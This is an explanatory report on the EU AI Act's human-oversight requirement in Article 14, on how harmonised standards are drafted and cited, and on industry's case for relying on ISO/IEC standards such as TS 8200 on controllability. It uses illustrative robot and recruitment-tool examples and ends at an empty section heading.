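# Industry's case for using ISO/IEC standards to meet the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement

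## What Article 14 requires and how a standard can prove compliance

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The heaviest technical requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, apply to high-risk systems. These fall into categories that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring or safety parts of regulated products. Most obligations fall on the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, has separate duties.

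Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, meaning that people must be able to follow what a system is doing and to overrule or stop it. The article is about a page long and contains almost no technical detail, which engineers would normally take from a standard. Industry groups such as DIGITALEUROPE and Bitkom want that detail to come, where possible, from the international standards of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), but the European Commission has ordered new European standards where it finds the international ones inconsistent with the Act.

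### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design and develop a high-risk system, including suitable interface tools, so that natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies) can effectively oversee it for as long as it is in use. Lawyers and engineers would call this a product-level requirement, because the particular system must meet it, whoever made the system and however they run their company. A screening tool that nobody can overrule fails Article 14 even if the employer using it has exemplary hiring procedures.

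Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most for the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. It allows two kinds of measure, alone or together. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, for example a screen that shows a recruiter why the tool ranked an applicant low. Or the provider can identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a recruiter read every application the tool would reject. In both cases the provider has to work out the measure before the system goes on sale, so it cannot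 leave customers to devise their own oversight.

Paragraph 4 is the part that any standard has to match most closely. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
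- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, especially where the system gives advice on decisions that people take;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

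These five points need very different tests. A tester can press the stop button and check what state the system stops in, though deciding what counts as a safe state takes some thought for a credit-scoring model, as opposed to a robot arm. A tester can also check that an override exists and that it works. Points (a) to (c) depend on what goes on in the overseer's mind. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats this as an open problem because it is hard to set clear standards for when an overseer recognises automation bias or sufficiently understands a system's limits, or for when oversight is effective at all.

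Paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 14 are in some tension. Paragraph 4 is about enabling people, so on its own it would only require a provider to show that an overseer could step in. But paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". An override that tired reviewers never use fairly easily satisfies paragraph 4, but it is doubtful that it satisfies paragraph 1.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

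### What the Commission ordered

In May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for it in a request numbered M/593. In June 2025 the Commission issued M/613 to match the final law. CEN and CENELEC call M/613 an amendment, but the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) formally repeals and replaces the 2023 decision, with the same list of standards.

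Human oversight is the fifth of the ten items on the list. The two-sentence instruction on it requires the standards to set up specifications for human oversight that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 14". Elsewhere in the request, the Commission refers to this instruction for rules on sector-specific oversight specifications, but it contains none. The reference looks like a leftover from earlier drafting.

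Under the general conditions for all ten items, the specifications may concern technology, process or methodology, so a standard does not have to consist of thresholds that a product must meet. But the specifications must be detailed enough to ensure compliance and, where applicable, include testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". These requirements are reasonable for a stop button but hard to meet for awareness of automation bias.

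The Commission also allows CEN and CENELEC to base a European standard fully or partly on an ISO or IEC text, but only if they can ensure that it is compatible with the purpose and approach of the Act, including its definitions and obligations. If a standard defines a term differently from the Act without contradicting it, the standard must point out the difference and state that the Act's definition prevails.

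Every harmonised standard must also include an Annex Z, which maps its clauses to the legal provisions they cover. If the standard covers a requirement only in part, the drafters must list the missing parts there too. They cannot claim that a clause covers a legal requirement if the clause only refers to another standard that addresses it. CEN and CENELEC therefore could not cover Article 14 with a one-line reference to an ISO/IEC document, however good the document.

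### From draft to citation

JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the subject, Commission officials attend meetings as counsellors and raise problems early, but do not draft.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where national members and other interested parties comment on it. A formal vote normally follows, and then CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The published standard has no special legal effect yet. The Commission must then assess it against the Act and, if the assessment is positive, cites it by publishing its reference in the Official Journal of the EU.

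European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards and then the extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2025 their technical boards took emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards could be available by the last quarter of 2026. If the enquiry on a draft was positive, members would skip the formal vote, and their comments would be held for the next version. A flaw found during the enquiry can therefore remain in the first edition.

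CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the standard on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Commission cited it on 14 October. As of 21 October, the other standards were still in development, including prEN 18229-1, the draft that covers human oversight.

### Four kinds of document that are easy to confuse

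People in this debate often say "standard" without saying which sort, and the legal consequences differ a great deal.

| Document | Where it comes from | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| International standard | ISO and IEC, whose joint subcommittee SC 42 writes the AI standards | No presumption of conformity |
| European adoption of an international standard | CEN and CENELEC take over the ISO/IEC text as a European standard | No presumption of conformity |
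| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC write it at the Commission's request, from scratch or from an ISO/IEC text | No presumption until citation |
| Cited harmonised standard | The same document, once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers |

A single text could pass through every row of the table if ISO and IEC publish it, CEN and CENELEC adopt it in answer to the Commission's request, and the Commission cites it. But each step takes a separate decision. The letters "EN" on a cover mean that the European bodies have adopted the document, but a buyer cannot tell from them whether it has any legal effect under the AI Act.

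A provider can still follow an uncited ISO/IEC standard and offer the results as evidence of good engineering. An authority may well find that evidence persuasive, but it doesn't have to accept it.

### What the presumption changes

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that applies one gets a presumption of conformity. Under *Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system that conforms to a cited standard counts as meeting the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". If a cited standard covered only points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), the provider would have to prove compliance with the rest of the article by other means.

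For the parts of Article 14 that a standard covers, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which, as the European Commission explains, have to disprove conformity. Without the presumption, the provider has to demonstrate in its technical documentation that the system meets Article 14, relying on its own reading of words like "effectively", which an authority can reject. The Commission went a little further in a reply to the European Ombudsman, where it wrote that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". That is roughly true in ordinary cases, but an authority with good enough evidence can still overturn the presumption.

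The effect of not having a cited standard depends on the type of system. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the rules for the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. For most of them, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system whether or not standards exist. A standard would not change that procedure, but it would make compliance easier to argue and reduce the provider's risk. For biometric systems, a provider that has applied harmonised standards can choose between self-assessment and assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body.

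Manufacturers of products covered by older EU safety laws, such as medical devices, follow the assessment procedures in those laws. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under Article 43 as amended in 2026, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. If neither covers human oversight, the manufacturer loses the option.

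The Commission can write common specifications as a substitute for harmonised standards under Article 41. It may do so if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline, but only when no cited standard covers the requirements and none is likely to within a reasonable period. The deadline has passed, but the second condition is harder to meet because drafts are on the way. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, and a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the common specifications. Article 42 has shortcuts for a few other requirements, including cybersecurity, but none for human oversight.

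### When Article 14 starts to apply

Under the original Act, Article 14 would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date, and the legislators gave the late standards as one reason. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 40, which is in a different part of the Act, has applied since August 2026, so the Commission can already cite standards for requirements that are not yet binding.

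A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting Article 14 until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

The European Parliament and Council also changed the law so that Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards are cited under that regulation, a manufacturer of an AI-controlled industrial robot, for example, can rely on those cited under the AI Act. For other regulated products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing safety law already protects people at least as well, and it can limit the application of Article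 14 in those cases.

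## The industry case for international standards and the agreements behind it

The later deadlines give JTC 21 more time but don't settle how much of its text should come from ISO and IEC. Trade associations were arguing for international standards before the Act existed. In August 2019, DIGITALEUROPE (2019), a Brussels association that represents over 45,000 businesses, told the EU institutions that AI companies need global scale and that global standards serve them better than regional or national ones. It added that standards have to work under many different value systems, so they are the wrong tool for codifying cultural norms or values.

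DIGITALEUROPE went further in *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (20 May 2025). It wrote that existing international standards can meet most regulatory needs, even in new areas such as AI, and that the EU should adopt them in full. It did not name any ISO/IEC standards on AI.

The same month, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, complained in *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* ("Creating competitive AI Act standards") of overly detailed, "homegrown European standards" and listed the texts it would rather build on. For AI these are ISO/IEC 42001, on managing an organisation's AI work, and ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management. In July 2025 the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) named the same two, plus ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment. It wrote in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that regional standards should be identical to ISO/IEC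 ones wherever possible.

Two other groups said much less on the subject. In *Unlocking innovation through simpler EU tech rules* (October 2025), CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, asked for the European standards to align with international frameworks, but its examples were the OECD and the G7, which are not standards bodies. In *Digital Omnibus* (July 2025), a summary of its demands, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) asked for a delay to the high-risk rules, and its call for international standards concerned cybersecurity certification.

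The May 2025 DIGITALEUROPE paper, the Bitkom and ICC papers and CCIA Europe's chapter on the AI Act argue for international standards in general. None of them mentions Article 14, the Act's human oversight requirement, or ISO/IEC TS 8200, the international specification on the controllability of AI systems. (DIGITALEUROPE does refer to "Arts 13 and 14", but of the EU's Standardisation Regulation.) Anyone who says that industry wants TS 8200 to cover Article 14 is applying a general argument to a case that these groups did not discuss.

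### The argument and the replies to it

Industry favours international standards because AI suppliers sell in many countries. The maker of a recruitment tool would rather build and test one override function than a separate one for each market. If the European standard were identical to the ISO/IEC one, the maker could use the same test results in Europe and elsewhere. This is a good argument for shared standards on overrides and stop buttons, which work the same way everywhere.

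The industry case is weaker where the overseer has to know what the oversight is meant to protect. Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. A standard that suits every value system would have to leave open which rights the overseer of a recruitment tool should watch for, and the provider would have to work that out alone. In 2019, DIGITALEUROPE suggested getting round this by having EU institutions get European policy objectives into the international texts early, but countries with no AI Act of their own would have to agree.

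DIGITALEUROPE also argues that diverging from international standards adds development time, costs and technical barriers to trade, because European versions often need additional specifications. That is plausible, but neither DIGITALEUROPE nor the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) estimates the cost for AI. The closest figure comes from AmCham EU, which says one of its members could face audit costs of more than €9 million across the 27 member states under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive. That figure covers compliance with an EU law, so it reveals little about the cost of departing from ISO standards. The ICC itself says it is unclear whether differences in terminology between standards bodies lead to significant differences in practice.

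Some of the cost comes from the law rather than the standard. A provider selling in the EU must satisfy Article 14 whichever standard it uses, so it has to fill any gap that an ISO/IEC text leaves.

The international standards that Bitkom and the ICC name do exist, as the groups point out, but they cover how a company manages its AI work and risks, and the Commission has already found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. Bitkom also asks for less than its complaint about homegrown standards suggests. It wants JTC 21 to write technical requirements that companies can carry out within their existing management systems, and it notes that 1.25 million sites worldwide hold certificates for ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. A new European standard on human oversight could meet that request.

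One objection is that these standards were not written for the AI Act. The ICC largely accepts this, saying that standards often grow out of the needs of developers and deployers rather than regulatory needs. DIGITALEUROPE accepted it outright in its *Digital simplification package* of 4 June 2025, two weeks after its paper on the standardisation system. It wrote that existing international standards "cannot simply be reused or slightly adapted" for the Act, whose requirements reflect European priorities and often call for new standards from scratch.

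The May paper was about the whole standardisation system, and in it DIGITALEUROPE wrote only that international standards could meet "most" needs. In June it was asking for more time, and the difficulty of the drafting supported that request. But where the two papers conflict, the June statement should count for more because it is specifically about the AI Act.

Finally, reusing international standards probably saves drafting time, but DIGITALEUROPE's own evidence points to a bottleneck in getting standards through assessment. Until mid-2022, only around 19 per cent of the standards that the European bodies submitted got a positive assessment from the Commission's external consultants. The association mainly blames a lack of legal clarity during drafting, particularly over Annex Z, for which a medical devices expert may have to consult more than 300 pages of rules and guidance. It proposes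 trained "Annex Z advisors" and earlier involvement of the assessors.

The 19 per cent figure is old and covers standards of every kind, so it is a poor forecast for AI standards. The European Commission has also decided to assess the AI standards with its own staff. They will still use the consultants' checklist, under which tests must be reproducible and requirements must apply to the product rather than to the competence or resources of the company behind it. An ISO/IEC text would have to pass the same checks, although its drafters were not writing for the Act.

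Some of the international standards were also unfinished. In *AI omnibus* (2026), published in February, DIGITALEUROPE expected the supporting international standards between April and September 2026 and several European ones in late 2026 or 2027. By then it was focusing mostly on the timetable. It wanted a separate, quick law to postpone the high-risk rules to the dates that now apply, and it wanted AI requirements for regulated products to be applied through existing sector laws. The legislators granted the delay and, for machinery, the move to sector law, but put both in a single package. Bitkom had asked for at least 24 extra months, while CCIA Europe and AmCham EU had asked for 12 months from when the standards became available.

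DIGITALEUROPE's most useful proposal for Article 14 may be its modular approach, in which companies could use partial standards for compliance as each becomes available. The Act allows for partial coverage, so the Commission could in principle cite only a short standard on stop functions.

### How the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements work

DIGITALEUROPE describes Europe as having a "default-to-international approach" and gives two agreements as evidence. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 is between ISO and CEN. The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, which replaced earlier ones, is between IEC and CENELEC and covers electrical and electronic standards. Both are meant to stop experts from writing the same standard twice, and they work in roughly the same way:

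1. **Choosing who leads.** Under the Vienna Agreement, ISO normally leads if it has a suitable project or can start one in time. CEN can lead instead, for example where the need is mainly European. The Frankfurt Agreement leans further towards the international side, as CENELEC offers new work to IEC first and proceeds alone only if IEC declines or cannot meet the timetable.
2. **Voting in parallel.** The draft goes to the members of both organisations at the same time, first for enquiry and then usually as a final draft. Each organisation counts the votes under its own rules, so a text can pass internationally and fail in Europe.
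3. **Adopting the text.** If both votes succeed, the same text appears as an international standard and as a European one, with "EN" in front of its number. The European bodies can also adopt a text with modifications, which they must identify, or write their own. National members then have to publish the European standard unchanged and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

In the AI regulation newsletter article *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) describes the usual result as two layers. ISO supplies the technical specification, and CEN works alongside ISO or builds on its specification, adding the Annex Z that links the text to EU law.

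Neither agreement exactly fits AI standards, because each pairs one international body with one European body, while SC 42 belongs to both ISO and IEC and JTC 21 to both CEN and CENELEC. The committees can still use the ISO–CEN procedure, as they did for the logging standard discussed below. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 both adopts international standards from SC 42 and writes its own to support EU legislation, so the agreements do not oblige it to adopt an ISO/IEC text.

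If ISO and IEC have already published a standard, the European bodies can put it through their own enquiry and adopt it later. They are doing this with ISO/IEC 42001, even though the Commission has rejected it for the Act's quality management requirement. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists 20 November 2025 as the start of the enquiry stage and 11 January 2028 as the planned publication date. Adopting the finished text would therefore take more than two years, and the standard would be published a month after Article 14 starts to apply to Annex III systems.

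Neither agreement can give a standard legal effect under the AI Act, because that requires citation by the Commission. ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that can agree on how to divide their work, but they have no power to decide what counts as compliance with an EU law. If adoption under the Vienna Agreement were enough, a vote among national standards bodies, some from outside the EU, would decide when an authority must presume that a product is lawful.

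In 2016, the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction*, a case about a building material, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. It relied on the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting and check the final text before publication. DIGITALEUROPE blames the changes that followed this ruling, together with new Commission guidance, for much of the delay in citing standards. The complaint may be fair about speed, but the ruling also explains why the Commission cannot accept a text just because ISO members have approved it.

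### A worked example: logging

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard in preparation, contains requirements for how AI systems should log events and a model of the information to record. Logs also matter for oversight, since a person trying to find out why a system went wrong will probably start with them.

DIN's *Artificial intelligence* dates the German standards body's project on the AI system logging standard from October 2024 and lists a working group in SC 42 and another in JTC 21 as responsible. The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), was open for voting from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026 and is marked "ISO/CEN parallel" on its cover. European national bodies ran their own consultations at the same time, including a Lithuanian one on CEN's *Artificial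 intelligence* (2025) from 28 November to 25 January. Smith reported that the text had reached the final draft stage by early June 2026.

JTC 21 has drafted a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, which also covers human oversight. It went to enquiry in May 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) and was still in development on 21 October. The Commission had not cited either document by then. The Serbian standards body ISS, a CEN member, labels standards "harmonized" in its catalogue only if they are cited in the Official Journal. Its entry for ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence*, lists the AI Act as related legislation but does not carry that label.

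Providers can already use the final draft of ISO/IEC 24970 to design a log, but neither its publication nor its European adoption will create a presumption of conformity with Article 12. prEN 18229-1 needs its own logging requirements because merely referring to ISO/IEC 24970 would not count as covering that article.

Logging is about as well suited to international reuse as any requirement in the Act, because a time-stamped record of an event is much the same in any country. Even so, the committees produced two documents. Human oversight involves more judgement about people and their rights, so I expect the European document to matter more there.

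### Who gets to write the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, objects to how the standards are made, wherever the text originates. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the group that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produce them, and that it could only review the finished standards and decide whether to endorse them. On 16 July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

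It argued that because harmonised standards are part of EU law, the public should be able to see who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. It said a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards.

That last claim is hard to check. The European Commission said in its February 2026 reply that it has no official statistics on whom the members of JTC 21 represent. The committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence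 against the charge of dominance, but "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and a headcount does not show who does the drafting.

The Commission also defended a central role for industry, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. Small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups all have EU-funded organisations that follow JTC 21. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management standards, but the environmental one seems mostly to observe.

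Industry defends the standards process as open and based on consensus. DIGITALEUROPE contrasts Europe with "non-market economies" that may produce standards faster but less inclusively and transparently, and it treats final approval by the national standards bodies as confirmation of consensus. Both points are weaker for the AI standards than for European standards in general, because the rules on affiliations limit transparency and the emergency procedure of October 2025 lets the most delayed drafts skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. The International Chamber of Commerce also wants open processes that include civil society. But it lists as a problem that some participants use standards projects to pursue public policy aims, even though harmonised standards exist to serve such aims.

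The preference for ISO/IEC texts makes this dispute more important. The Commission acknowledged in the same reply that the consumer, union, environmental and small-business organisations still have difficulty contributing to international standards. If JTC 21 adopted more of its text from SC 42, then SC 42, where those groups have less influence, would make more of the decisions. The groups could still comment during the European enquiry, but by then SC 42 would have settled most of the wording, and any change would create the divergence that industry wants to avoid.

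The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was mainly concerned with transparency. She noted in a letter of 30 April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026) that the Court of Justice had recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards but had not decided whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants. The Commission maintained that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

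The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and gives their standards a meaningful review before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are outside her remit.

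DIGITALEUROPE argued in May 2025 that the Standardisation Regulation needed no full revision. However, the Commission has since proposed a new regulation to replace it, as Adach (2026) reported in October in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for the industry group OpenForum Europe.

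## Control and oversight in ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC TS 8200

Two documents from SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, relate more directly to Article 14 than the management standards that Bitkom and the ICC named. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines AI terms. ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) covers controllability, roughly whether someone or something outside an AI system can change what it is doing.

### The vocabulary

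ISO/IEC 22989 defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in its functioning. It also defines seven levels of automation. At the lowest level, an operator fully controls the system. The second level is assistance. In partial automation, some sub-functions run by themselves under an external agent's control. In conditional automation, the system performs a specific task while an external agent stands ready to take over. With high automation, the system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention, and with full automation it performs the whole mission that way. The top level is autonomy, where the system can change its own goals or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight.

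This scale could help with Article 14(3), which ties the amount of oversight to a system's autonomy. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, point out that neither the proposals nor the provisional agreement on the Act classified levels of autonomy. But the Act uses "autonomy" more broadly than ISO/IEC 22989, in which only a system at the very top of the scale is autonomous. Under the Act, AI systems have "varying levels of autonomy", so even a CV-ranking tool may have some. A European standard that borrowed the scale would have to explain this difference.

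ISO/IEC 22989 sets no requirements for oversight, so a provider can use its terms correctly and still sell a system that nobody can stop.

### What TS 8200 contains

TS stands for Technical Specification, which ISO and IEC publish when a subject is still developing or when they do not yet expect enough agreement for a full International Standard. The committee's members approve it without the wider vote of national bodies required for a draft International Standard, and they review it after three years instead of five. A Technical Specification can contain requirements. ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), has a clause of them but describes itself as primarily guidance for design and use. It could not become a harmonised standard in its present form, because a harmonised standard has to be a full European standard.

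ISO/IEC sells the 34-page text for 159 Swiss francs. The free preview has the definitions and the start of the overview, but not the requirements in clause 7 or the detailed test methods in clause 9.

ISO/IEC uses "control" here in the engineering sense of monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting any difference. (In ISO/IEC 23894, the risk management standard on Bitkom's list, the word instead means an organisation's ability to restrict risky activities.) A system is controllable if it can show its states to a controller and change state by accepting and carrying out the controller's instructions.

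The first condition is state observability. A state is a stage of operation, such as "driving normally" or "halted". ISO/IEC recommends that each state be meaningful for the system's purpose and last long enough for a tester to check it. Qualified people should be able to observe the state, for example through logs, and a defined set of operations should produce it.

The second condition concerns state transitions. A controller acts through control points, which can be physical switches, software functions or components that receive signals. A state is safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Uncertain states count as unsafe, so a provider cannot call a state safe just because nobody has found a problem with it. The worst case is an "out of control" state, in which the system can no longer receive or execute instructions, for example because the connection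 has failed.

Control can also pass from one controller to another. One controller releases a set of control points and the other takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. The handover takes time, energy and other resources, and may have side effects on the surroundings. There can be uncertainty on both sides during the handover, which designers should remove or reduce. The provider has to test all this, verifying that the controls work as specified and validating that they do the job in actual use.

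### A robot that needs an operator in four seconds

A hypothetical warehouse robot shows why these details matter. It is driving at 1.5 metres per second when it detects an object 6 metres ahead that it cannot classify. It asks a remote operator to take over, and the operator has four seconds to prevent a collision.

Suppose the alert takes half a second to arrive, the operator needs three seconds to understand the scene, and taking over the controls takes one more. The handover then takes 4.5 seconds, which is too long even though every component works. If the robot slows to 0.5 metres per second as soon as it asks for help, the operator has 12 seconds, ignoring braking time. The robot should also stop by itself if no confirmation arrives, because a lost message could otherwise leave it moving with nobody in charge.

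The terms in TS 8200 let an engineer specify who has control at each moment, how long a handover may take and what happens if it fails. A tester can then run the handover several hundred times and measure it. Choosing the safe state still takes judgement, because stopping is not always safe, for example when a robot would block a fire exit.

The three seconds are the hardest part to specify, because an operator who has just started a shift may need two seconds and one who has watched twelve screens since morning may need eight. The provider can find out how long operators need by testing real operators under realistic workloads, but not by testing the control interface alone.

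### The difference between controllability and oversight

ISO/IEC calls controllability a "technical prerequisite" of human oversight, which is fair because nobody can oversee a system effectively without a way to intervene. But a system can be fully controllable without any human overseeing it.

One reason is the phrase "another external agent". TS 8200 treats a controllable AI system as a pair of systems, one that performs the AI task and one that controls it. The controlling system counts as the external agent, and it could be a program. A credit-scoring model that monitoring software pauses whenever its scores drift would be controllable in this sense, even if no employee could pause it, but it would fail Article 14, which requires oversight by natural persons. Griesel and Matschak note that the Commission's original proposal assigned some oversight to the "user", who could have been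 a company, and that the later text removed the ambiguity.

The other reason is that being able to intervene is different from knowing when to. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) distinguishes causal power, the ability to change a system's behaviour or the effects of its output, from epistemic access, knowing enough to make an informed decision. Points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), on overriding and stopping, are about causal power. Automation bias may still distort the intentions of an overseer who has both causal power and epistemic access.

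The Act does not define human oversight. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024) calls this regrettable and builds a definition from provisions scattered across the Act. It defines oversight as a natural person's effective capacity to supervise a system throughout its life, interpret its outputs and give it orders, including to stop. The person must have the right competence, training and authority. TS 8200 covers giving orders extensively and supervision to some extent, but it says much less about interpreting outputs and hardly addresses the person's competence.

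The table compares the public definitions and clause headings of TS 8200 with the five abilities in Article 14(4).

| Ability | TS 8200 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Partly covered | The system has to show its states, but seeing a state is not the same as understanding what the system can and cannot do |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Not covered | No definition or heading mentions over-reliance on the system |
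| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Not covered | Observation concerns the system's state, not what a particular output means |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Partly covered | An override can be a control instruction, but the definitions do not deal with undoing a decision that has already taken effect |
| (e) Intervene or stop in a safe state | Covered | Control points, transitions and safe states are the core of the document, though the provider must make sure that the controller is a person |

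ISO/IEC presents controllability as especially important where the underlying techniques cannot provide full explainability, so it is partly a fallback for when nobody can interpret the system properly. This supports the mark for point (c), which may look harsh because a good display of the system's state would help anyone reading its output.

Even for point (e), stopping is not always safe. Griesel and Matschak give the example of a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during surgery, which could be fatal to simply switch off. Parliament wanted an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks, but the final text omits it.

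### A recruiter who almost never says no

The gaps matter most for software that advises people. For example, a tool that ranks CVs might produce 500 rankings a month (the numbers are again illustrative). The recruiter can reject any of them with one click, but she typically rejects two a month.

When a tester tries the reject button on all 500 rankings, it works every time. The recruiter can see the ranking and the tool responds to her commands, so it appears to meet both conditions for controllability. On the ISO/IEC 22989 scale, it would probably count as assistance because it formally only advises the recruiter, although in practice it makes nearly all the decisions.

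Two rejections out of 500 may be consistent with good oversight if the tool is very good, in which case a recruiter who rejected more of its rankings would be doing harm. To check, the provider could give test recruiters 40 rankings that each wrongly put a clearly qualified applicant at the bottom, say because of a career break, and count how many they catch. If they catch 35, the low rejection rate is reassuring, but if they catch three, it is hard to argue that people can "effectively" oversee this tool, as Article 14(1) requires.

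The provider could then change the design, for example by having recruiters read a few CVs before they see the ranking, and repeat the test. This makes oversight at least partly a testable property of the product. The result still depends on the employer, since a recruiter with ten seconds per ranking will catch less than one with ten minutes. The provider can state the workload it tested but can't make the employer keep to it.

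### Why JTC 21 wrote its own text

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, compared the available standards with the draft Act early on. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., 2023) found that the international standards JTC 21 was then considering partially covered the requirements for trustworthy AI. JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the final Act and the publication of TS 8200.

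In a later brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the JRC accepted that no standard can prescribe the right oversight measures for every system. It said a standard should instead set clear requirements for how providers select, implement and test those measures, with verifiable outcomes and with people taking part in the tests where necessary. The planted-mistakes test would fit that description. The JRC suggested that an upcoming ISO/IEC text could be a solid foundation for transparency, but it named no such text for human oversight.

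The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that by September 2024 JTC 21 had declined to develop its trustworthiness standard jointly with ISO/IEC, citing the specific European context. This ruled out industry's preferred route for human oversight, at least for the first edition.

### What the European draft adds

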